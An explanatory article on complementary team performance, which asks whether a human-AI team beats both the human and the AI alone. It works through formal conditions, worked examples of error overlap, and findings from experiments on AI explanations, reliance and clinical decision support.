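# Complementary team performance: must a human-AI team beat both the human and the AI alone?

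## What does it take for a human-AI team to beat both of its members?

Complementary team performance is a standard for evaluating people who make decisions with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). Together, the person and the AI must do better than either would alone. A radiologist who reads scans with diagnostic software meets the standard only if the pair makes fewer mistakes than the radiologist or the software would alone. The standard became prominent through experiments on AI explanations that Bansal, Wu and colleagues reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021).

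In most of this research, a human-AI team is a person who sees an AI system's recommendation and then makes the final decision. The human made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024).

The formal test needs a set of cases with known correct answers. The human, the AI and the team each answer every case, and each receives a loss, which is its average error: the share of wrong answers in a classification task, say, or the average miss in dollars when the task is to estimate prices. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the condition as

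L_team < min(L_human, L_AI)

The team's loss must be lower than both the human's and the AI's when each works alone, so a team that only ties with its better member does not qualify. The comparison also assumes that each member can do the task alone.

Augmentation is a weaker standard that requires only that the team do better than the human alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this "human augmentation" and call complementary performance "human-AI synergy." They discuss an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which people alone judged 55 percent of the reviews correctly, the AI alone 73 percent, and people with the AI's advice 69 percent, so the team achieved augmentation but not complementary performance. With the same design and bird photographs, people alone reached 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the team 90 percent, which meets both standards.

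The two standards also give different results across a large set of studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI and found that people working with it scored about half a standard deviation above people working alone, but about a third of a standard deviation below the better of the human or AI alone. However, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a measurement of the AI alone. Augmentation, meaning that the team outperforms the human alone, may be enough where law or ethics keeps the AI from deciding alone, and whether a team should have to beat both members is disputed.

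### One hundred yes-or-no cases

Suppose an AI and a human each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on 84, the human is right on 80, and both are wrong on the same 8. Then they must both be right on 72 questions and disagree on the other 20. The AI is right on 12 of those 20, and the human is right on 8.

If the team keeps every answer on which its members agree, its score is 72 plus the number of disagreements it settles correctly. Always following the AI settles 12 of the 20 disagreements correctly and gives 84, so the team must settle at least 13 correctly to beat the AI. Tossing a coin gives 82 on average, which is worse than the AI but better than the human, so even choosing blindly between the two answers would show augmentation. Perfect choices give 92, but a person without the answer key cannot count on making them. Later work therefore compares teams with a rational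 benchmark, the best expected score given what is known at the time.

To beat both members, the team needs more good overrides than bad ones. It gains a point on the AI each time the human rightly rejects the AI's answer and loses one each time the human wrongly rejects it. The human's first answer was right in only 8 of the 20 disagreements, so always sticking to it would bring the team down to 80, while always yielding would leave the team at 84, the same as the AI alone.

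In another case, the AI is still right on 84 questions and the human on 80, but the 16 questions the AI gets wrong are all among the 20 the human gets wrong.

| | Errors partly shared | All AI errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 80 |
| Only the AI right | 12 | 4 |
| Only the human right | 8 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 16 |
| Best score from choosing between the two answers | 92 | 84 |

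The members now disagree on four questions, and the AI is right on all four. Every override is a mistake. The ceiling has dropped to 84, and no skill in choosing between the two answers can lift the team above the AI. The solo scores give no hint of the difference. Error overlap, the extent to which the two members are wrong on the same cases, decides whether there is anything to gain. (Had the errors in the example been unrelated, the members would have shared only about three of them, and the ceiling would have been close to 97.)

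A human-AI team can beat both of its members only if they make different errors and someone can tell, at least some of the time, which of them is right.

The ceiling is stricter for yes-or-no questions, because two members who are both wrong have given the same wrong answer. With more options, the team can reach an answer that neither member proposed. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, imagine a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and software that finds no tumour. If the radiologist looks at the image regions that drove the software's result and combines them with the patient's history, the two may arrive at the correct diagnosis, a benign tumour. Hemmer and colleagues therefore distinguish the gain a team could make by picking the better of two answers from the gain it could make only by producing a new one.

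### Where different errors come from

Hemmer and colleagues trace differences in error to unequal information and unequal capability. Information is unequal when one member has facts that the other lacks. A radiologist can question the patient and read the medical record, while the software may have only the X-ray image. The AI can also have information that the human lacks, as when a driver-assistance system uses laser measurements that the driver cannot see. Capability is unequal when the two process the same facts differently. An AI model learns patterns, some very faint, from a large body of training data. People can learn a task from a few examples and apply a general understanding of the physical and social world.

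An experiment on house prices isolated the effect of giving people information that the AI lacked. The AI model estimated prices from the street, the city, the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms and the floor area, and its average error over 15 houses was $163,080. The 101 participants had the same data, and about half of them also saw a photograph of each house. Participants first gave their own estimate, then saw the AI's and adjusted theirs. Before seeing the AI's estimates, those with the photograph had an average error of $200,510 and those without it $251,282. With the AI's help, the group without the photograph reduced its error to $160,095, too close to the AI's error to rule out chance. The photograph was enough for the other group to clearly beat the AI, with an error of $148,009, even though its members were considerably worse than the AI on their own.

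To vary capability, Hemmer and colleagues had 144 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories with advice from one of two AI models. They trained one model in the ordinary way. The other, the complementary model, also learned from human answers, which pushed it towards correctly classifying the images that people find hard. On the 15 images in the experiment, each model alone was wrong 26.7 percent of the time, and people alone about 30 percent. Teams were wrong 24.7 percent of the time with the ordinary model and 14.6 percent with the complementary model.

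That is a large effect for two models of equal accuracy, but the models were equally accurate only because the researchers chose 15 images on which they would tie. On the full set of test images, the complementary model was wrong 33.8 percent of the time, against 26.7 percent for the ordinary one, so training it to be a better partner had reduced its accuracy alone. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit to the team would outweigh that loss over the full range of images.

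### Telling who is right

A team can gain when its members make different errors, but this doesn't guarantee a gain. In the 100-question example, the human still has to recognise some of the eight questions that they get right and the AI gets wrong. Going with whichever member is more confident seems the obvious way to choose between their answers.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that a fixed rule for turning the two members' probabilities into a single yes or no, such as averaging them or going with the more extreme one, can score below the less accurate member. This is true of every such rule except those that practically always defer to the same member. The proof assumes that both members are calibrated, which means that among the cases to which a member gives a 70 percent chance of "yes", the answer is yes 70 percent of the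 time.

A member that is calibrated over all its cases may be badly miscalibrated on those where the other member disagrees. Suppose the AI gives 90 percent to "yes" on 100 cases and is right on 90 of them. If the human disagrees on exactly the ten that the AI gets wrong, then the AI is 90 percent confident and wrong every time the team has to choose between them. The only exception is certainty. A calibrated member is never wrong when it assigns a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so a team can safely let one member decide and let the other overrule it only when certain that the first is wrong.

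This worst-case theorem rules out a guarantee, but a particular rule may still work well on a particular task. Peng and colleagues name two conditions that make combining predictions succeed in other settings. Either the members make independent errors, or there is past data on how their predictions relate to each other and to the true outcomes. A person who sees a recommendation and a percentage for the first time can't be sure that either condition holds.

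A statistical rule can do well with such data even when the human is the weaker member. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, asked neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models, now several generations old, to pick the real summary of a study over a subtly altered copy. The models were slightly more accurate, but adding a human improved every team of models as long as the rule weighted each answer by its confidence. Without the weights, adding a human did not reliably help. In a second task, with noisy images, the weights made no difference to human-machine teams. A formula chose the final answer in both tasks, so the study shows that the human answers held useful information, but not that a person looking at the AI's answer could have made the same use of that information.

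Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that teams did so much better with birds than with hotel reviews because people who are good at a task are probably also good at knowing when to trust their own answer over the AI's. If so, people may be least able to judge the AI on the tasks where they most need to. This is a plausible guess, but comparing the tasks does not test it directly.

### How much error overlap is too much

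Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to quantify how much the members' errors can overlap if the team is still to beat both of them. They measure overlap by error correlation, which is 0 when the members' errors are unrelated and 1 when the members are wrong on exactly the same cases. In the 100-question example, the correlation is about 0.33. It rises to about 0.87 when the human also gets wrong every question the AI gets wrong.

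The theorem concerns rules that compute the team's answer from the members' two answers and two confidence scores, such as siding with the more confident member, weighted averaging, and learned policies for passing cases from one member to the other. It doesn't cover discussion in which the members come up with a new answer. Some such rule can beat the better member if and only if the correlation between the members' errors is below a threshold.

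When the two members disagree, always siding with the more accurate one gives the right answer in a certain share of cases, 12 out of 20 or 60 percent in the example. A rule that uses confidence has to improve on that share. Guo and colleagues model confidence with signal detection theory, a standard account of perception in which each member receives a noisy internal signal and is more confident the further the signal lies from the dividing line. As the members' errors become more correlated, a larger share of the remaining disagreements are cases in which both are unsure, and confidence is a poor guide to who is right in those cases. The threshold is the level of correlation at which even the best use of confidence does no better than always siding with the more accurate member.

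The threshold has a simple value only when the two members are equally accurate and do little better than chance, in which case it roughly equals their accuracy. The paper applies this approximation to members who are right 80 percent of the time and gives their threshold as 0.8, but its own formula gives 3.2, and no correlation can exceed 1. So 0.8 is not a usable cutoff for a pair like the one in the example. The paper also says near-perfect members need almost uncorrelated errors, although under the approximation the threshold rises with accuracy.

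Guo and colleagues tested their theory on 4,000 pairings of a person with an AI model from ImageNet-16H, a collection of noisy photographs in 16 categories. The predicted team accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the accuracy the pairs achieved, and the correlation was 0.91 in a second image collection, CIFAR-10H. Pairs below the threshold gained an average of 4.2 percent over their better member, while pairs above it gained 0.3 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The threshold falls as the number of answer options rises, and it was about 0.2 with 16 categories. However, a formula merged answers that people and models had given separately, so the fit is little evidence of what people do when they see an AI's advice.

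Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), who collected the ImageNet-16H data, had already called correlation "the key limiting factor" in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two people. They measured it on the underlying confidence scores, so the 0.4 is not comparable with the threshold of 0.2. But in their model, a higher correlation can help when one member is far more accurate than the other, because a statistical rule can then use the weaker member's scores to cancel some of the noise in the stronger member's.

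### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can know exactly how reliable they and the AI are and still combine their own judgment with the AI's advice badly. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study one such mistake, called correlation neglect, in which the person treats the AI's advice as independent of what they already know, although both rest partly on the same evidence. For example, a physician who has read a test result counts it twice if they take an AI recommendation based on that same result as independent confirmation.

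In their model, the human estimates an unknown quantity from a pool of equally informative clues. The human and the AI each have some of the clues, and each averages its own. Informational overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. An ideal reasoner who knows λ discounts the repeated clues and does better than either member alone whenever the AI adds any new information. Within the model, every failure to reach complementary performance therefore comes from misuse of the AI's advice.

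For a person with correlation neglect, the expected squared error is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

The three τ terms are the precision (the inverse of the variance) of the background knowledge, the human's clues and the AI's clues. The first part of the sum, 1/T, is the error the human would make if the sources really were independent. The rest is the error added by overlap, which is zero when λ is zero. The human's error alone is 1/(τ_0 + τ_H), and the AI's error alone is 1/(τ_0 + τ_A).

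Comparing these three errors yields four regimes. In *augmentation*, the assisted human does better than the unassisted human, and in *impairment*, the assisted human does worse. In *complementarity*, the assisted human beats both the unassisted human and the AI alone. In *automation*, the AI alone does best. These regimes can overlap. Complementarity always includes augmentation, and augmentation can occur together with automation, as in the hotel-review experiment, where assistance improved people's performance but the AI alone did better still.

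The regime depends on the overlap and the AI's strength. The table gives the results for a human whose clues are exactly as informative as the background knowledge, and expresses the AI's strength as a multiple of the human's.

| Overlap | Human alone is best | Team is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | up to 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 67% | up to 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
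| 85% | up to 1 | never | above 1 |

Even a weak AI helps when the overlap is below 50 percent, because it brings more new clues than repeated ones. Above 50 percent, a weak AI does harm, because double counting does more damage than the few new clues can make up for. From 75 percent upwards, the team is never the best choice, however strong the AI, though the exact cutoff depends on how the human's clues compare with the background knowledge.

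Amin and colleagues offer no new data. Their evidence for the bias comes from earlier experiments, including Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann's work on how people form beliefs. They conclude that a strong enough AI working alone will beat the team wherever there is some overlap. This conclusion assumes that the person never learns to discount repeated evidence, and that a better AI draws more clues from the same pool, so the overlap stays the same as the AI improves. New sensors would change the overlap, as would people shifting their attention to what the AI cannot observe. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss, much as Hemmer and colleagues did with their complementary image model, and designing displays that separate new evidence from evidence the person already has.

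## What have experiments found, and did explanations help?

In published experiments, people who received AI recommendations with explanations made better decisions than people working alone. This seemed to support what many researchers expected before 2021, that explanations would help people recognise an AI's mistakes. For example, a person who can see which words led the AI to classify a review as fake may notice that those words are not evidence that it is fake. Bansal and colleagues reviewed these experiments and found that the AI alone had outscored the team in all seven recent studies with complete figures. The table shows four of these studies.

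| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income category (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

These teams achieved augmentation, but the AI alone would have done better. Bansal and colleagues suggest two reasons. The AI was often so much more accurate than the people that they may have been wrong nearly every time it was, which left them little to correct. The experiments may also have led people to always trust the AI or never trust it.

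### An experiment with room for a gain

Bansal and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which the human and the AI were about equally good at the task. They recruited 1,626 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same with book reviews, and some answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was RoBERTa, an older language model that the researchers trained separately for each kind of task.

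Each review task used 50 clear-cut reviews, of which the AI classified 84 percent correctly. People in pilot studies scored 87 percent on beer reviews and 85 percent on book reviews. On the 20 LSAT questions, the AI scored 65 percent and pilot participants 67 percent.

The pay rewarded people for beating the AI. Participants earned five cents for each review they judged correctly, plus 50 cents if they got more than 90 percent right or a dollar for more than 95 percent. The AI was right on 84 percent of reviews, so copying it earned no bonus. The incentive to beat the AI was weaker on the LSAT, where bonuses started at 30, 50 and 85 percent, because participants could reach two of the three thresholds by copying the AI.

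About 100 people took part in each condition. One group worked alone, and a baseline group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence score. The remaining groups also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- The first kind explained only the AI's answer, by highlighting the words in a review that most supported it.
- The second explained the AI's two likeliest answers, with a different colour for each.
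- The adaptive kind explained one answer when the AI was confident and two when it was not.

Software chose the highlighted words by estimating how much each had influenced the AI. In case poor explanations were the problem, one researcher also chose phrases by hand for a second version of the adaptive condition. The LSAT explanations were short written arguments that the researchers adapted from a test-preparation book or wrote themselves. All participants learned the correct answer after each case.

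Every group that had the AI's help achieved complementary performance on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time, the AI 84 percent, and the baseline team 89 percent. In relative terms, the baseline team was 2.2 percent more accurate than people alone on book reviews and 20.1 percent more accurate on the LSAT.

But the explanations did not significantly improve scores beyond what teams achieved with the recommendation and confidence score. On beer reviews, teams that saw an explanation of the AI's answer scored 88 percent, one point below the baseline teams. Given the size of the groups and the spread of their scores, such an explanation is unlikely to improve scores on that task by more than about one percentage point. The hand-picked phrases did no better than the software's, although 70 percent of people who saw them with beer reviews found the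 AI useful, compared with 57 percent of the baseline group.

Since every team saw a confidence score, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the score and how much from the recommendation.

### Why explanations added nothing

Bansal and colleagues also found that, on beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The explanations had made people rely on the AI more without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

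The adaptive explanations were meant to prevent this by showing people the case for the other answer on the 25 reviews in each set where the AI was least confident. Those reviews included seven of the AI's eight errors. People agreed with the AI less often on them, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. The AI was right on the other 18, so participants who doubted its answers still had to work out which ones were wrong.

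Few people seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. Bansal and colleagues classified 409 written comments about how participants had used the AI. Only 17 described using an explanation to test the AI's reasoning, while 29 described using one to read the text faster.

Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about a book, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5 percent more accurate than people who saw only the confidence score. Most people working alone got most of these reviews right, so the AI's errors may have been obvious enough that participants learned to distrust it. In about 30 percent of the comments on the book task, participants said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23 percent for beer reviews and 11 percent for the LSAT.

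Error overlap may also explain why the AI's advice helped so little with books. The beer reviews and LSAT questions included many items that the AI got right and most people found hard. The book reviews included few, even though the AI was exactly as accurate on books as on beer. Bansal and colleagues conclude that human and AI errors were more strongly correlated on the book task, but this seems inconsistent with their finding that most people were right where the AI was wrong. Perhaps different people made mistakes on different book reviews, which would leave few where advice could help most of them.

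Bansal and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They measured only accuracy, although some participants reported that the highlights saved them time. Their tasks needed no specialist training, and a doctor might use explanations differently from a crowd worker. They tried only two formats, highlighted words and short arguments. They showed the AI's answer before people had formed their own, which may have anchored people to it. They also selected cases on which the human and the AI were about equally accurate, so their results show that teams can beat both members but give little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

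Explanations written by newer language models have had mixed results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more often but no more accurate on average, and fewer people beat the AI when the explanations were persuasive. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations improved people's accuracy on LSAT questions. The AI alone scored 60 percent, people who saw only its prediction scored 48.5 percent, and people who also saw a language model's explanations scored 72.5 percent. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw explanations answered 47.5 percent correctly, compared with 27.5 percent for people who saw only the prediction. One difference from the 2021 experiment is that Bansal's baseline team had already beaten the AI on the LSAT, whereas here people who saw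 only the prediction did much worse than the AI and had more to gain.

### The record up to 2023

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams scored 0.23 standard deviations below the human or the AI alone, whichever did better (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 below), but 0.64 standard deviations above the human alone.

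On decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, teams performed an average of 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the human and the AI alone. On creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, they performed 0.19 standard deviations better. Only 34 of the 370 measurements came from creative tasks, and that advantage could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

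Which member was stronger mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, the team beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, and when the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 short of it. Part of this difference arises because people made the final decision. If they had ignored the AI completely, the team would have tied with the better member in the first case and fallen short of it in the second. But ignoring the AI can't produce a gain of 0.46, so the people who were better than the AI must have made good use of its advice.

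Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to the teams' results. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found a possible reason. In most experiments, participants never learned whether their answers were right. When participants saw explanations without this feedback, teams scored about 0.31 standard deviations below the better of the human and the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, teams scored about 0.3 above, though the uncertainty range includes zero.

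This would make sense if people need to see explanations succeed and fail before they can judge them. However, only ten of the papers included any feedback, and none compared people who received it with people who didn't. Bansal's participants also got feedback after every case, and their teams beat both the human alone and the AI alone, with or without explanations. Feedback may therefore matter more than explanations.

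According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the experiments behind these averages predate the leading language models and mostly used systems that sort cases into categories. Results also varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular team.

### Experiments with newer language models

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, assembled 1,886 questions that tested knowledge, factual accuracy, reading of long documents and detection of deception. In the main comparison, people and an AI, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, answered separately, and a rule based on their confidence chose between the AI's answer and the majority answer of a few people. The researchers dropped one set of questions that was too easy for the AI and used others to tune the rule, which left 952 for the test. People scored 49.9 percent, the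 AI 68.9 percent and the combination 69.3 percent.

That gain was about four questions, and the experiment was far too small to distinguish it from chance. People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, so choosing perfectly between their answers could have added about nine percentage points to the AI's accuracy. The rule found few of these questions because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

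The AI's 19-point lead over people can't be the whole explanation, because a larger follow-up found the same problem with evenly matched members. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 questions related to AI safety and models from Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini families. Groups of three people voting on each answer scored 62.5 percent, and Sonnet scored 65.3 percent. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0 percent. The rules that Shi and colleagues tried for combining the two scored, on average, 0.3 points below the better member.

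People who saw the AI's work were less useful as a check on it. Some groups saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, each with a short reason. Their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong was 20.6 percent, compared with 36.7 percent for unassisted groups. Their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got right was 7.3 points higher than that of unassisted groups. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't establish cause, but Bansal and colleagues had seen the same pattern with highlighted words and a much weaker AI.

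Teams did better in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which had 69 participants play a stock-ordering game in a classroom. In each round, players decided how much of a fashion product to order before they knew the demand. They saw one recommendation from a conventional ordering formula and another from a language model, along with the model's reasoning. The language model worked the same way as in the paper's main benchmark, which used Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

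Baek and colleagues scored profit as a share of what a player could have earned by meeting all demand with nothing left over. Teams averaged 0.534, about 10 percent more than the better of the human and AI results, which averaged 0.484 over three products. However, people in the "human alone" condition had seen the formula's recommendation, so the experiment measures what a language model adds for people who already have some software.

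An average like this can hide a simple sorting effect. If weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it, the team average could beat both solo averages without anyone beating both the AI and their own solo score. Nobody played the same product with and without the language model, so Baek and colleagues proved a lower bound on the share of people who really gained:

share who gained ≥ the largest value of F_solo(t) − F_team(t)

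Here F_solo(t) is the share of people for whom the better of their own score and the AI's is at most t, and F_team(t) is the share whose team score is at most t. Suppose 80 percent of people could reach at most 0.5 without teaming up, but only 20 percent have a team score that low. Then teaming up must have lifted at least 60 percent of people past 0.5. In the game, this lower bound was 60, 30 and 36 percent for the three products, though the average gain per person was clearly above zero for only one of them.

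People playing the game had several advantages over those answering questions in Xu's study. The players were already nearly as good as the AI, they saw the results of their orders as they played, and they could notice things the AI missed. For example, some orders for one product never arrived. The language model sometimes kept counting them as stock on the way, and players corrected for this by ordering more.

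### Doctors who answered first

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, combine a formal analysis with data from seven medical studies. They prove that the override rule from the 100-question example holds generally. If the AI is more accurate than the human and the team keeps every answer the human and AI agree on, the team beats both if and only if it makes more good overrides than bad ones.

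| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |

The teams beat both the doctors and the AI in the three studies where the doctors alone did better than the AI, but not in the four where the AI did better. This matches the pattern in the meta-analysis. On spinal X-rays, the doctors led the AI by only three answers out of 288. Only the X-ray and colorectal studies used real AI systems, and the other five used simulated ones.

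Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI weakens people's ability to correct it. But their own counts suggest that doctors in these four studies overruled the AI too often. Doctors who started with a wrong answer kept it about two-thirds of the time when the AI was right, while those who started with a right answer gave it up only 14 percent of the time when the AI was wrong.

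Bansal's crowd workers made the opposite mistake when they accepted wrong answers that came with explanations. Both groups may have held on to the answer that came first, since the doctors committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, while the crowd workers saw the AI's answer first. Doctors also have expertise that crowd workers lack, so only an experiment that varied the order for the same kind of participant could show whether order is the reason.

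## How much of the possible gain do teams capture?

Complementary performance is a pass-or-fail test. A team passes if it beats its better member by one question in a hundred, whether it could have gained two questions or twenty, and fails if it falls one question short of that member's score, even if there was nothing to gain. Jessica Hullman's research group at Northwestern University has replaced this test with a scale that runs from the better member's score to the best expected score from choosing between the two members' answers.

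Researchers usually define "appropriate reliance" on an AI as accepting its recommendation when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition doesn't separate different kinds of mistakes. It also depends on hindsight. If an AI is right in nine out of ten cases of a certain kind, following it every time may be the best choice available, yet the usual definition counts following it in the tenth case as an error.

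The definition can lead to contradictory conclusions. Suppose the team in the 100-question example follows the AI on 17 of the 20 disagreements and scores 83. It would have scored 84 by always following the AI, so it seems to rely on the AI too little. But seven of its nine mistakes on the disagreements came from accepting a wrong recommendation, so it also seems to rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found both conclusions in the literature, sometimes about the same kind of result.

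### The baseline and the benchmark

Guo and colleagues compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the human's own answer and the AI's and has to pick one. This decision-maker knows how often the human and the AI are each right in each kind of case, and always picks the answer with the higher expected score.

The *rational baseline* is the best score from picking one member and following it on every case. The *rational benchmark* is the best expected score from picking case by case, using only what is visible at the time:

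baseline = max(human's average score, AI's average score)

benchmark = average over all cases of max(human's expected score, AI's expected score)

In the second formula, the expected scores depend on the case and the two answers. The benchmark is never below the baseline, because the ideal decision-maker can ignore the extra information. The possible gain is the benchmark minus the baseline.

In the example, the baseline is 84. Suppose the 20 disagreements fall into two topics. The AI is right on ten of the 12 disagreements in the first topic, and the human is right on six of the eight in the second. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the first topic and the human on the second, which settles 16 disagreements correctly. Adding the 72 questions that both members get right gives a benchmark of 88.

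To reach the ceiling of 92, a person would have to spot the four exceptions, two in each topic. Nothing visible distinguishes them from the other questions, so better judgement could not help the person find them.

### Two ways to fall short

A team can fall short of the benchmark because the person follows the AI too often or too rarely, or because they follow it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate these two causes using the *reliance level*, which is how often the person adopts the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The ideal decision-maker in the example follows the AI on 12 of the 20 disagreements, a reliance level of 60 percent.

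Suppose a real team follows the AI on 14 of them and scores 86. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the AI 14 times would do so on all 12 questions in the first topic and on two in the second. On each of those two, the AI has a one-in-four chance of being right and the human three in four, so following the AI lowers the expected score by half a point. The best expected score at the team's reliance level is therefore 87.

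| | Score | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | 84 | 0% |
| Team | 86 | 50% |
| Best score at the team's reliance level | 87 | 75% |
| Rational benchmark | 88 | 100% |

The team captured half of the possible gain. Its *reliance loss*, the drop from 88 to 87, comes from following the AI too often. Its *discrimination loss*, the drop from 87 to 86, comes from following the AI on the wrong questions. Each loss is a quarter of the possible gain.

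Unlike comparing reliance levels directly, measuring both losses in points shows how much a wrong reliance level lowers the team's score. If the human and the AI were equally likely to be right on every disagreement, any reliance level would give the same expected score, so a team far from the "correct" level would lose nothing. The two losses also call for different remedies. Telling people how accurate the AI is overall may correct their reliance level, but they need case-by-case clues to know when to follow the AI. Guo and colleagues concede that a change aimed at one loss will probably affect the other too.

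The benchmark is an ideal decision-maker who can only choose between the human's answer and the AI's, so a team that comes up with a third answer could beat it. It suits yes-or-no questions better than price estimates, where people often settle on a figure between their own and the AI's.

### Three experiments on the new scale

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to the law-school questions from Bansal's 2021 experiment. The teams beat the baseline in every condition but captured only a small part of the possible gain.

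The reanalysis also suggests that over-reliance, which Bansal and colleagues had blamed, was a minor problem. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the remaining loss was discrimination loss, and no type of explanation significantly reduced either kind of loss. On this evidence, people needed help recognising which particular questions the AI got wrong, and making them more sceptical of it in general would have helped little.

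How much they could have gained is less certain. To calculate a benchmark, researchers need to know how often each member is right in cases of the same kind, but with written questions almost every case is unique. Guo and colleagues estimated the benchmark in two ways. The generous estimate treats every case as its own kind, so it again relies on hindsight. The cautious estimate groups similar cases together. Their main charts use the generous estimate, so they probably exaggerate the room for improvement. Under the cautious estimate, there was still considerable room, and discrimination loss was still the larger part.

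They also reanalysed an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so far ahead of the people that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. This choice of task made the teams almost certain to fail to beat the AI, so their failure is weak evidence of how well people use advice.

The last reanalysis concerns whether people should answer before they see the AI's recommendation. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked online participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others gave their own first and then revised it. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first were better at judging how often to follow the AI (a lower reliance loss) but slightly worse at judging when to follow it (a higher discrimination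 loss). This finding is shaky because their paper's appendix, which repeats the analysis with the cautious benchmark, describes the opposite effect on reliance loss.

### What information people leave unused

A large discrimination loss shows that people follow the AI on the wrong cases, but not what they overlooked. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, developed a measure for this, *complementary information value*. It rests on the idea that any information a person uses should show up in their decisions. If an ideal decision-maker who already knows someone's decisions could score higher by also seeing a further signal, then that person has not fully used the signal. In symbols,

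value of V to an agent = R(D and V) − R(D)

where D stands for the agent's decisions, V for the signal, and R for the best expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees what is in the brackets. A value near zero means either that the signal is useless for the task or that the agent has already made use of it.

Signals can be more useful together than separately. In the 100-question example, suppose the AI is more likely to be right whichever way the two members disagree. Someone who knows only the AI's answers can expect to get 84 right, and learning the human's answers doesn't raise that, because following the AI is still best. If they also learn each question's topic, they can expect 88, because they can then tell when to follow the human instead.

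To test the idea, Guo and colleagues had 421 people estimate house prices in Ames, Iowa. Participants saw six facts about each house, but two, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, were labelled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and shown on altered scales, so people could make little sense of them. They first estimated 12 prices alone, then revised their estimates after seeing the AI's estimates.

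Each participant worked with one of two AI models. One used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first model's data so that the two would be about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 percent. But the first model's predictions had more than twice the complementary information value, because it also used the two facts that people could not interpret.

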